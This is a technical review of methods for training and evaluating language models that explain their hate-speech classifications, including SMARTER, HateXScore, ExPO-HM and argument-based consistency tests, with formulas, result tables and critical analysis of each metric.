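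No human raters judged HARE's explanations, partly because the researchers thought the material too offensive to show them. Instead, GPT-4 scored the explanations of 50 posts that every student model had labelled correctly. It gave both HARE versions higher scores than the student trained on the annotators' statements, which writes a single line such as "The post targets women and implies are weak". GPT-4's instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the criteria, so HARE's longer explanations had an advantage regardless of whether they were true. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 also tends to prefer longer text.

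### SMARTER, stage one: explaining the wrong label on purpose

HARE needs a teacher's explanations for a whole training set. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) designed *SMARTER* to work with a few dozen or a few hundred labelled posts. They used two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a variant of FLAN-T5 with 3 billion (T5 below).

Both models first trained on HateCOT, a general collection of 52,137 explanations, three for each post. Nghiem and Daumé (2024), in *HateCOT*, had built it from eight older datasets by giving GPT-3.5 each post with its correct label, the label's definition and the annotators' notes. Stage one of SMARTER then goes as follows:

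1. The model trains on $K$ posts for each label, with explanations from the same source. $K$ ranges from 16 to 256.
2. The model explains each post given the correct label, and then again given each wrong label. Chatbots tend to go along with what a user suggests, so it usually obliges.
3. A program pairs the answer for the correct label (the "chosen" one) with each answer for a wrong label (the "rejected" ones).
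4. The model trains to prefer the chosen answers.

For the hiring sentence, the chosen answer might be that it implies women are less qualified and is therefore implicit hate. The rejected answer might be that it raises a fair concern about standards and is therefore not hate. The 768 posts, 256 for each of three labels, yield 1,536 such pairs without further annotation.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which for each pair minimises

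$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_c)}{p_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{p(y_r)}{p_0(y_r)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The probability that the model now gives an answer is $p$, and $p_0$ is the same probability before this step. At the start $p$ equals $p_0$, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 1/150 as likely, the term in brackets is about 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

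The method ranks answers only by whether their labels are correct, so a careless explanation of the correct label always ranks above a thoughtful explanation of a wrong one. It never compares two explanations of the same label.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the per-label F1 scores. SMARTER uses 256 posts per label. The last column shows results for sorting implicit hate into the six categories of *Latent Hatred*.

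| System | HateXplain | Latent Hatred, 3 labels | Latent Hatred, 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SMARTER stage one | 64 | 69 | 60 |
| T5, SMARTER stage one | 62 | 65 | 59 |
| Llama, all training posts, labels only | 72 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5-chat, no examples | 56 | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-5-chat, 16 examples per label | 62 | 60 | 40 |

SMARTER used 6%, 7% and 57% of the available training posts in the three tasks. On HateXplain, Llama scored 52 as downloaded, 58 after training on HateCOT and the 256 posts per label, and 64 after DPO. The contrast between paired answers seems to matter, because a related method that marks each answer as acceptable or not, without pairing them, didn't help on HateXplain and lowered the scores on the other two tasks.

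Training on 7% of the *Latent Hatred* posts gave a better result than training on all of them, but balanced labels may account for part of the 7-point lead. Harmless tweets make up most of the collection, while SMARTER trained on equal numbers for each label and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in the test too. The newest general model in the comparison is the September 2025 version of GPT-5-chat, so we can't tell from the table whether a small trained model still beats the leading models of late 2026.

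### SMARTER, stage two: learning from the other model

Nghiem and colleagues asked 14 American crowd workers which model's explanations were better before the two models trained on each other's explanations. Both models had been trained on 128 posts per label and had explained the same 342 HateXplain posts, with the correct label given for each. Workers preferred Llama's explanation for 73 of the 98 normal posts but split almost evenly on the offensive and hateful posts, choosing Llama's for 127 of 244.

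Each model then trained on the other's explanations of 128 further posts per label. T5's macro-F1 on HateXplain rose from 60 to 66, but only to 62 when it trained on the same number of posts without Llama's explanations. Llama's macro-F1 fell from 63 to 58 when it was fine-tuned on T5's explanations, and DPO recovered only a little of the loss.

The explanations people preferred also made better training data, which gives limited support to the idea that the two kinds of quality go together. The support is limited because the preference came entirely from normal posts, where there is nothing harmful to explain. The researchers also collected no ratings after the exchange, so it is unknown whether T5's 6-point gain came with explanations that readers would like better.

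In at least one case, the exchange replaced a good explanation with a bad one. A tweet from *Latent Hatred* says that people "aren't buying the lie", attacks diversity and dares readers to prove the author wrong. Llama at first explained that the tweet presents diversity as harmful, indirectly disparaging people of colour, and labelled it implicit hate, as the annotators had. After training on T5's explanations, it wrote that the post "simply expresses a belief that diversity is a lie" and involves no prejudice. The second explanation is as fluent as the first and fits its label, "not hate", just as well, so a reader who saw only that explanation could not tell from its style that anything was wrong.

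### Better detectors without better explanations

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, states the common view strongly, claiming that this kind of training teaches a model "how to think about toxicity rather than just memorizing patterns". If that were true, detection and explanation should improve together.

Human ratings of explanations from models trained on HateCOT were mixed. Nghiem and Daumé showed workers pairs of explanations written by the same model before and after HateCOT training, for posts it had labelled the same way both times. Workers chose the later explanation in 75% of 250 votes for a FLAN-T5 variant, but in only 56% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 54% for the 13-billion version. The margin of error is at least 6 points, so the 54% result is compatible with no preference, even though the same training more than doubled that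 model's F1 on HateXplain.

In a second test, workers rated explanations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness and soundness, and both averages were above 3.2. Nghiem and Daumé report that models with better detection scores tended to get higher ratings. But they compared only three models on each dataset, and the 600 ratings work out to one per explanation, so we can't check whether raters agreed.

Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Explainable Hate Speech Detection via Model Distillation*, criticise earlier work, including HARE, for using explanations to improve detection without assessing their quality. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on explanations written by the 70-billion version and had people judge how complete and correct the resulting explanations were. The smaller model was better at detection than the larger one, but its explanations were only as good. A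 later study of memes, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), also suggests that detection can improve more than explanations do, though it relies on automatic metrics to assess the explanations. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one collection from 70.3% to 72.9%, while BERTScore rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 and METEOR from 0.43 to 0.44.

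Detectors can also improve without explanations. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, fine-tuned models that turn a text into a single vector, using only the labels "hate" and "no hate". These models beat earlier methods, including one that trains on chain-of-thought explanations, by up to 1.1 points of macro-F1 on the collection used for training and up to 20.4 points on others. This weakens the case that a detector needs explanations to generalise, but it doesn't prove that explanations are useless as training data, because the models are newer and mostly larger than HARE's students.

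### What the teacher misreads

A student model can learn only from the explanations its teacher writes, and teachers handle some hateful content poorly. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o often misreads hate expressed through metaphor, and that the specialised safety models ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard often classify it as harmless. Current models may well do better, but *LEAF* (Lang, Hong and colleagues), which applies distillation to hateful videos, still describes large models that process images and text as strongly biased towards "benign" verdicts.

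Checking the teacher's labels makes this gap harder to close. Piot and Parapar started with 2,993 posts and kept the 2,296 that the teacher had labelled correctly, discarding 23%. HARE keeps the posts that the teacher labels incorrectly, but trains only on their labels, without explanations. If the teacher tends to mislabel posts that use metaphors, the student is trained on few explanations of them, although moderators would most want explanations for these posts.

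HateCOT gives the teacher model the correct label, so every post gets an explanation. But the teacher may then invent a reason for a label it would not have chosen itself. SMARTER relies on models doing this when it prompts them to defend wrong labels.

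## HateXScore (2026): scoring an explanation without a reference answer

BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT score an explanation by comparing it with a good one already written for the same post, which new posts on a platform don't have. In *HateXScore*, Yujia Hu and Roy Ka-Wei Lee propose a metric that needs no such reference. It checks whether an explanation states a verdict, quotes words that influenced the model's decision, names the group under attack, and is internally consistent.

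### Four parts and their average

HateXScore is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{H + Q + T + C}{4}$$

$H$ is 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "Conclusion: hateful", and 0 if it doesn't.

$Q$ is *quotation faithfulness*. A program masks the words that the explanation quotes, and the model judges the post again. If the model gives its verdict a probability of $p$ for the full post and $p'$ for the masked one, then

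$$Q = \begin{cases} |p - p'| & \text{if the verdict is "hateful"} \\ 1 - |p - p'| & \text{if the verdict is "harmless"} \end{cases}$$

The idea is that a hateful verdict should depend on the quoted words, while the verdict on a harmless post should change little if a few of its words are hidden.

$T$ is 1 if the explanation names a target group from a list of protected groups. HateXScore provides lists based on the policies of the United Nations, Meta, YouTube and Twitter, and users choose one. $C$, the consistency check, is 1 if the explanation names a group and $Q$ is above 0.3.

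Suppose a model classifies the hiring sentence as hateful with a probability of 0.80. Its explanation is that "lower our standards" implies women are less qualified, followed by the conclusion "hateful". Masking those three words lowers the probability to 0.35, so $Q$ is 0.45. The other three parts are 1, and the score is $3.45/4 = 0.86$.

Small changes can greatly affect this score. If masking lowered the probability by 0.29 instead of 0.31, $C$ would drop from 1 to 0 and the total from 0.83 to 0.57. The choice of list matters even more. Meta's list and the Korean version of the United Nations list include women, but the English UN list does not. With the English UN list, $T$ and $C$ would both be 0, and the same explanation would score 0.36.

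### A harmless post, correctly judged

Suppose the post is a complaint about a bus company: "Late again, what a useless service." The model writes that "useless service" criticises a business and attacks nobody for who they are, and it concludes that the post is harmless. Masking the quoted words moves the probability by 0.05, so $Q$ is 0.95. The post targets no protected group, so the explanation names none, and $T$ and $C$ are 0. The verdict is correct and the explanation is sensible, but the total is only $(1 + 0.95 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.49$. Even a perfect $Q$ would raise it only to 0.5.

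The conference's record of the paper doesn't link to any code, but the published results show that the researchers can't have scored every harmless verdict this way. If $C$ requires a named group, its average can't exceed the average of $T$. Yet GPT-4o averages 0.527 for $T$ and 0.949 for $C$ on HASOC, a collection of about 1,600 posts, half of them hateful. The program must have given credit for consistency to some explanations that named no group. The bus explanation would score 0.74 under such a rule.

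This affects how we read a comparison the researchers made at a cut-off of 0.5. They asked annotators who was right when a model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label. The annotators sided with the model in 74.8% of cases where its explanation scored above 0.5, but in only 22.7% of the others. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, every "harmless" verdict without a named group would score 0.5 or less, however good its explanation. The comparison could then partly reflect the annotators' preference for the verdict "hateful". The researchers' own example of a "harmless" verdict, on a post that demands a 75% cut in immigration, doesn't show whether they used the printed formulas. Their table gives $Q = 0$ and $T = 1$, while their discussion gives $Q = 1$ and $T = 0$, and the total is exactly 0.5 in both cases.

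The more generous rule has its own problem, because it gives "harmless" verdicts high scores almost automatically. With two worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 50.4% and an F1 of 0.057 on HASOC, which implies that it called about 98% of the posts harmless and caught about 3% of the hateful ones. Its HateXScore was 0.933. HASOC may count some offensive posts as hateful that don't fit the prompt's narrower definition of hate speech, so the F1 may understate how defensible GPT-4o's verdicts are. But two models' average HateXScores are hard to compare if one model calls far more posts harmless.

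### Accurate models with low scores

The researchers tested seven models on six collections in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows results for four of the models on HateCheck, a set of short posts written to test hate speech detectors. More than two thirds of the posts are hateful, so "harmless" verdicts distort these averages less than they would in a set with more harmless posts.

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation ($Q$) | Target ($T$) | Consistency ($C$) | HateXScore |
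|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 92.7% | 0.751 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 0.850 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 85.1% | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.3% | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.240 | 0.551 |

Mistral and the large Gemma model are about equally accurate, but Mistral's explanations score much lower. Mistral usually names a group, so most of the difference comes from the quotations. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, which is the best argument for such a metric.

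It is less clear what a low $Q$ shows about a model's reasoning. Mistral may have quoted words that didn't influence it, or it may have quoted too little. With two worked examples in the prompt, its $Q$ on HateCheck tripled to 0.464 and its HateXScore rose to 0.734, while its accuracy hardly changed (87.9%). The examples probably showed it how to lay out an explanation. Llama's score fell from 0.850 to 0.539, and its accuracy fell to 53.0%. The two prompts therefore rank Llama and Mistral in opposite orders, although the researchers describe the pattern across models as broadly the same under both.

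### The metric as a fourth annotator

To compare the metric with human judgment, three annotators judged 600 explanations by GPT-4o. They answered yes or no to whether each explanation quoted faithfully and whether it identified the target group. On quotation, Fleiss' kappa among the three was 0.758. Adding the metric's $Q$ as a fourth rater, converted to a yes or no at the threshold, raised kappa to 0.783. For target groups, kappa was 0.731 among the annotators and 0.746 with the metric added.

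Four raters form six pairs, and three of those pairs consist of two people, so half of the 0.783 reflects how well the annotators agreed with each other. If all four raters said "yes" about equally often, a metric that agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.40 would still give a combined figure of about 0.58. Working backwards from 0.783 gives about 0.81 between the metric and a person, which would be very good, but the researchers don't report that number. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, is clearer because it reports the two kinds of agreement separately, with a kappa of 0.71 between its model judge and people and 0.76 between pairs of people.

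The larger difficulty is that the annotators couldn't see how masking changed GPT-4o's probabilities. They read the post and the explanation and judged whether the quoted words looked like good grounds for the verdict, which is a test of plausibility. A high kappa shows that masking the words people consider important also tends to change the model's probabilities. This is useful to know, but it doesn't confirm that the masking test has found the model's actual reasons.

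The sample was also favourable. GPT-4o is good at quoting and at naming groups, so the annotators probably saw few explanations like Mistral's. They rated two of the four parts, and nobody rated the total. Hu and Lee (2026) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* submitted with the paper that the annotation took place in person, but they don't describe recruitment in the paper, so readers can't tell how independent the annotators were.

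### Masking words when the harm is implied

Masking makes the most sense for a post that contains a slur, because a model that relied on the slur should change its prediction when the slur is removed. The hiring sentence has no such word. With "lower our standards" masked, the model reads "we shouldn't … to hire more women" and may still infer the meaning, so a correct explanation could get a low $Q$. Any explanation that quotes the entire sentence would get a high $Q$, whether or not it is correct, because masking leaves nothing to object to. The researchers acknowledge that finding and masking the relevant words is prone to error in nuanced or figurative text.

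The paper's results don't show how serious the problem is. GPT-4o's average $Q$ is 0.677 both on HateXplain, where the hate is mostly explicit, and on *Latent Hatred*. These averages are little reassurance, because harmless posts make up 50% of the first test set and 62% of the second. A model whose probabilities never moved would get a $Q$ of 1 for every post it called harmless and 0 for every post it called hateful, so its average would be the share of posts it called harmless. Separate averages for the two verdicts would show how serious the problem is, and they would be easy to publish.

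Even a perfect masking test would not check whether an explanation gets the implied statement right. HateXScore would give equal scores to two explanations of the post about the Hamas election that quoted the same words, named the same group and reached the same verdict, even if one said the post portrays Muslims as authoritarian and the other, like GPT-2's, said it portrays them as terrorists. Overlap metrics do compare the stereotype with a reference explanation, though only crudely.

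The same gap lets an explanation that misreads a post get a perfect score. One post in the paper says that calling certain people "white trash" is an insult to styrofoam, and adds that the Klan is despicable. The dataset labels it harmless, presumably because its target is the Ku Klux Klan. A model called it hateful, on the grounds that "white trash" is a slur against White people, and its explanation scored 1.0. The researchers use this example to show that damaging an explanation lowers its score, which fell to 0.5 when they changed the quotation to "white bubble" or deleted the mention of White people. But the metric cannot detect that the original explanation may have missed the point of the post.

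### A model as the judge

A language model can read an explanation for its meaning, so it might notice when the explanation names the wrong stereotype. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one in *ExPO-HM* to evaluate a system that explains a meme before deciding whether it is hateful. They gave GPT-4o mini a human-written explanation, the system's explanation and the system's verdict, and asked it to rate how well the two explanations align on a scale from 0 to 10. A 9 or 10 means the system captured all the key points, a 5 or 6 means it captured some, and a 0 means it was completely wrong or unrelated.

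This judge still needs a reference, and it depends on the reference more than a human rater would because the prompt doesn't include the meme. If the system found a second, equally valid implication, the judge couldn't verify it. The judge is better than BERTScore at detecting whether two texts make the same point. The need for references also limited where Mei and colleagues could use the method. Only one of their three meme collections had explanations written by people, and its test set contains 246 memes, all hateful.

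The researchers repeated the evaluation with four other judges and with BERTScore. The table compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: one without further training, one with standard reinforcement learning, and ExPO-HM.

| Judge | Untrained | Standard reinforcement learning | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
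| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| BERTScore (different scale) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

All the judges ranked ExPO-HM first, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of judge. The scores do, however. Gemma rated the same explanations "good" that GPT-5 rated barely "satisfactory", so a 6.2 in one paper can't be compared with a 6.2 in another that used a different judge. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence, as Alali and colleagues found with counterspeech.

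A second check used a reworded prompt, which changed no average by more than 0.2. But the new prompt also added a rule that an explanation leading to the wrong verdict could get at most 2 points. Since the averages hardly changed, GPT-4o mini was either already giving such explanations low scores or not applying the rule.

If explanations lost marks for reaching the wrong verdict, the scores partly measure detection. Suppose an explanation gets 7 when its verdict is correct and 2 when it is wrong. A system that recognises 70% of the hateful memes then averages 5.5, and one that recognises 80% averages 6.0, even if both explain the memes they recognise equally well. ExPO-HM was the better detector, with an F1 of 81.1 against 74.5 for standard reinforcement learning. Human raters also mark down explanations with wrong verdicts, with good reason. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators gave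 such explanations lower marks for content, even when the writing was fluent. Averaging scores over correctly judged posts alone would separate explanation quality from detection.

Mei and colleagues also had three people rate how helpful each explanation was, from 0 to 4. Explanations from standard reinforcement learning averaged 1.6, and those from ExPO-HM averaged 2.2. The judge also scored ExPO-HM higher, and the researchers call the agreement high. But with only two systems, random scoring would match the human ranking half the time.

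### Uncertainty as a substitute for a reference

For the two collections without human explanations, Mei and colleagues used a measure called *conditional decision entropy*. The model writes an explanation $e$ for a meme $x$, and the program then looks at how sure the model is of its verdict $d$:

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_d p(d \mid e, x)\,\log p(d \mid e, x)$$

With two possible verdicts, a 50–50 split gives 0.69, a probability of 0.9 for one verdict gives 0.33, and 0.99 gives 0.06. The researchers average this value over 16 explanations per meme. They reason that a good explanation should leave little uncertainty in the model's verdict.

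Like $Q$, this measures the model's probabilities, not the content of the explanation. A confident wrong verdict scores as well as a confident correct one. After standard reinforcement learning, the model's average entropy was lower for wrong verdicts (0.226) than for correct ones (0.278). Across 60 training runs, lower entropy did correlate with higher marks from the judge (Spearman correlation of -0.81). But that correlation compares whole systems, and better-trained systems tend to be both more confident and better at explaining. ExPO-HM's entropy of 0.03 is weak evidence of good explanations, because its training rewarded it for being confident when it was right.

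### How often judges agree with people

Model judges are fairly accurate when the task is to assign a label. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched the human label for 788 of 900 texts, or 87.6%. Most of its clear errors were false alarms. It labeled 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless. Rating an explanation is harder because the judge must decide both what the post implies and whether the explanation conveys it.

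*HARM* has three tiers of explanations. The first uses only the post, the second adds the annotators' label, and the third also adds their stereotype annotation. Four open models rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and they rated the higher-tier explanation higher in only 11% to 19% of pairs. Guessing between two explanations would give 50%, so the models at first seem to be very poor judges.

Those percentages mostly can't be read as disagreement, because ties counted as errors. With five possible ratings, two decent explanations of the same post will often both get a 4. The expected order is also doubtful. When crowd workers ranked the explanations of 200 posts, they preferred the higher tier in 55% to 61% of cases, depending on the pair, and ranked all three in the expected order 23% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. These figures come from the 343 of 600 annotations that passed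 quality checks.

The reward models in *HARM* give scores with decimals, so ties can't explain their results. In pairs about offensive posts, one of these models, ArmoRM, scored the third tier above the second only 28% of the time, while people preferred the third tier 59% of the time. To find out why, the researchers rewrote some explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes. One concerned a joke about a computer that was painted black to make it faster and then stopped working. The original explanation said that the joke implies Black people don't work. ArmoRM's reward rose from 0.0015 to 0.0295 when this was changed to say only that a metaphor "can invoke racial stereotypes". The four model judges' ratings were less correlated with how inoffensive an explanation was, at most 0.13 compared with up to 0.45 for ArmoRM.

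The researchers then trained their own scoring model, also called HARM, to follow the order of the tiers. It ranks the third tier above the first in 87% of pairs, while people do so in only 61%. If its errors are unrelated to people's preferences, it would agree with a person on about $0.87 \times 0.61 + 0.13 \times 0.39 = 58\%$ of these pairs. The training corrected ArmoRM's tendency to score offensive content low, but it did so by teaching the model an order that people follow only loosely. A test against individual human rankings would show how well the model's scores match readers' preferences.

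## Testing whether a model's explanation agrees with its verdict

HateXScore counts an explanation as consistent if it names a group and quotes words that influenced the verdict. A model could pass that check and still contradict its own reasons when prompted about them again. Some researchers therefore prompt the model a second time to test whether its answers still agree with its reasons, and whether those reasons support its verdict or the opposite one. Their tests need no reference explanation, which helps if toxicity has no single correct explanation.

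### Doing without an answer key

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that human explanations can't serve as the correct answer. People understand toxicity in different ways and often can't fully express their reasons, whether by highlighting words or writing sentences. Collecting explanations from many people would capture more of these views, but the researchers see no systematic way to compare a model's text with such a varied set.

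A statement can have more than one right explanation. This is a good argument against relying on a single reference explanation, but a weaker one against using references at all, because some explanations are still wrong. The *ToxiREX* annotators accepted many of each other's readings but rejected others as misreadings. Human explanations can rule out such errors even if they can't establish one correct answer.

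Mothilal and colleagues also reject existing tests of faithfulness, following Parcalabescu and Frank's *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). Some of these tests insert words into the input, and others add a mistake to the model's written reasoning to see whether the final answer changes. Both kinds compare the model's outputs without examining its internal workings. A model could produce its verdicts and explanations by different internal processes and still give matching answers, so passing is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed so widely from test to test that the tests are unlikely to all measure the same property.

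A model's explanations can help an observer predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model saw an answer from another model and tried to predict that model's behaviour. It predicted better when it also saw the other model's explanation of the answer. This test does more than check whether an explanation matches a verdict, but it doesn't reveal the internal process of the model being predicted.

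### Three rounds of questions

Mothilal and colleagues chose a different standard, asking how a rational person with all the relevant knowledge would justify the verdict. They later published the paper as *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, which describes the method better than the earlier title because no human takes part in the evaluation.

Their standard comes from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. In that field, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Mothilal and colleagues turn this into five conditions for a set of reasons:

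1. The reasons are relevant to the text and don't repeat each other.
2. They already use everything in the text that matters.
3. They already include any outside knowledge that matters.
4. If the verdict is "toxic", each reason is sufficient by itself.
5. If the verdict is "not toxic", each reason is necessary.

The last two conditions differ because one kind of harm is enough to make a text toxic, but a harmless text must be free of every kind. Suppose a model calls a post harmless because it contains no slur, no threat and no stereotype. If the third reason is removed, the other two don't rule out a stereotype, so they don't fully support the verdict.

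The researchers test these conditions in three rounds. The model has no memory of earlier rounds, so each prompt repeats the text and any reasons needed for that round.

1. **Justify.** The model says whether the text is toxic and lists its reasons, which should be "non-redundant and jointly sufficient".
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model sees its verdict and all its reasons, and says whether any further reason is required. It answers once about reasons found in the text and once about reasons that draw on outside information. The ideal answer is no both times.
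3. **Uphold the verdict.** If the verdict was "toxic", the model sees one reason at a time and again says whether another is required. The ideal answer is no. If the verdict was "not toxic", it sees all the reasons except one, and the ideal answer is yes.

The second and third rounds state the verdict as a fact ("Given below is a toxic text"), so they test whether the model rates its reasons as complete, not whether those reasons would lead it to the same verdict again.

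### Six scores and one angry comment

The scores combine two quantities. *Confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, and *similarity* comes from a small language model that compares two texts. The first four scores work as follows:

- *Strength of support* adds together the model's confidence in a reason and the reason's similarity to the text, with weights, and averages the result over all reasons.
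- *Diversity* compares the reasons in pairs. It is high when the model is confident in both reasons and they say different things.
- *Unused internal information* and *unused external information* apply to any new reasons from the second round. They are high when the model is confident in the new reasons and these differ from the original ones, so lower is better.

The last two scores apply to the third round. In simplified form they are

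$$\text{sufficiency} = d\,(1-I), \qquad \text{necessity} = d\,I$$

where $d$ is the model's confidence in the ideal answer and $I$ is how much any new reasons add. A model that says one reason is enough should have nothing to add, so a high $I$ lowers its sufficiency score. A model that says a reason is missing should be able to supply one, so a high $I$ raises its necessity score.

In one example, an online commenter calls the businessman Eddie Lampert a "bastard" who should be "drawn and quartered" because the commenter's spouse is about to lose a pension. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled the comment toxic and gave four reasons: the profanity and violent language, the personal attack on Lampert, the frustration that a lost pension can evoke, and the hopeless tone. Strength of support was 0.74 and diversity was 0.38, both high compared with the model's averages.

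In the third round, the model's answer was that the profanity and violent language were not enough to make the comment toxic. This reason scored 0.04 for sufficiency, which a $d$ of 0.08 and an $I$ of 0.5 would produce, for example. The model's next answer was that the third reason, about the pension, was enough, and this reason scored 0.80. Mothilal and colleagues rightly present the contrast as a sign of inconsistency, but the higher score also went to a much worse reason. Calling for someone to be drawn and quartered is plausibly toxic, while being upset about a pension isn't.

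In one example from the second round, the text says people with disabilities should not have the same rights as others. Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, first listed discrimination, dehumanisation and generalisation as its reasons. When asked whether the text provided any further reason, it answered yes and added "insensitivity and ableism". This mostly repeats the earlier reasons, so the score for unused internal information was fairly low, at 0.34. It would have been 0 if the model had added nothing.

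### Good lists of reasons, poor defences of them

The researchers tested three Llama models and Ministral on 1,024 texts from each of five collections, including HateXplain and ToxiGen. They chose mostly toxic texts. The table averages each model's results over the five collections.

| Model | Strength of support | Diversity | Toxic: says one reason is enough | Sufficiency | Not toxic: says another reason is needed | Necessity |
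|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.04 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.30 | 77% | 0.36 | 22% | 0.11 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.38 | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0% | 0.04 | 63% | 0.30 |

The largest Llama gave the strongest and most varied reasons. It rated the full set of reasons as sufficient in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the collection and the question. But it usually rated any single reason as insufficient for a toxic verdict, and it rarely detected that a reason for a harmless verdict was missing. A model that accepted several reasons as enough and rejected one as too few, regardless of their content, would produce the same pattern.

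Ministral's necessity score is misleading for a similar reason. The model almost never accepted a set of reasons as complete, which is the right answer when a reason is missing. The score also comes from few texts (only two on HateXplain) because Ministral labelled so few as harmless.

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning about toxicity breaks down under questioning. Some strong evidence for this comes from the third round, where the smallest Llama's answers about toxic texts were irrelevant to the question in at least 60% of cases on every collection, and Ministral's in at least 51%. Other failures may come from the prompts. The first prompt requires reasons that are jointly sufficient, so a model that follows it literally may give several reasons, none of which is enough alone. The later prompts include an instruction to provide "any additional reason(s) you have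 identified". The 8-billion-parameter Llama described its reasons as complete in about half of cases but added more at least 80% of the time, either because it contradicted itself or because it was following that instruction.

The fourth condition is also a poor fit for implied meaning. An explanation of the hiring sentence might give two reasons, first that the speaker links hiring more women with lower standards, and then that this link makes sense only if women are less qualified. These reasons are steps in one argument, like the chains in SLIGHT. A sensible reader could judge that neither is enough without the other, and the explanation would then get a low sufficiency score.

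To check that the scores respond to deliberate damage, the researchers swapped reasons between texts. Strength of support fell by 17% and diversity by 22%, but the researchers had also halved the confidence of the swapped reasons, which guaranteed part of the drop. They acknowledge that they have no independent way to measure how well the scores work. They still use the first two scores to describe the models' explanations as highly plausible, without asking any readers.

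### Does the explanation support the verdict?

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, test whether a model's explanation agrees with its verdict, which the three rounds assume. They asked models whether hotel and product reviews were truthful or deceptive. This task is far from hate speech, but it also involves a verdict followed by an explanation. In one example, GPT-4 gave essentially the same reason, a lot of positive language, both for calling a review truthful and for calling it deceptive, so that reason can't explain why the model chose one verdict over the other.

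Their measure compares the odds of the verdict with and without the explanation:

$$C = \log\frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question with the review, $e$ is the explanation, $a$ is the model's verdict and $\neg a$ is the opposite verdict. If a model calls the hiring sentence harmful with a probability of 0.80, and adding its explanation to the input raises this to 0.95, then $C$ is $\log 19 - \log 4 = 1.56$. If the probability instead falls to 0.60, $C$ is -0.98. Zhao and Daumé call a score above 2 consistent and one below 0 inconsistent.

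They first fine-tuned three models on the labels because the original models did little better than guessing. After fine-tuning, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations were inconsistent by their measure, compared with 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's.

These percentages may exaggerate the problem. The models had learned to give a verdict straight after a review, so any text in between might lower the verdict's probability. Even a small drop gives a negative score. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, $C$ is -1.12, although the model still strongly favors the same verdict. Scoring an irrelevant sentence in place of the explanation would show how much of the effect comes from the format, but Zhao and Daumé don't report such a test.

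They then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. Each model wrote 80 explanations per review, and a program ranked them by $C$. The model was then trained to favour explanations at the top of the ranking over those at the bottom, using direct preference optimisation, as in SMARTER. Unlike SMARTER's ranking, this one compares different explanations of the same verdict. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, though Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero.

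Zhao and Daumé tested whether the new explanations were also more faithful. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do, so they trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 of the first model's verdicts, with or without explanations. The student then had to predict that model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing any explanations. The table shows the student's F1, averaged over the two training sizes.

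| Student learns from | Mistral, hotels | Llama 2, hotels | Yi-1.5, hotels | Mistral, products | Llama 2, products | Yi-1.5, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 55.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| Verdicts and ordinary explanations | 66.2 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| Verdicts and consistent explanations | 69.8 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 85.2 |

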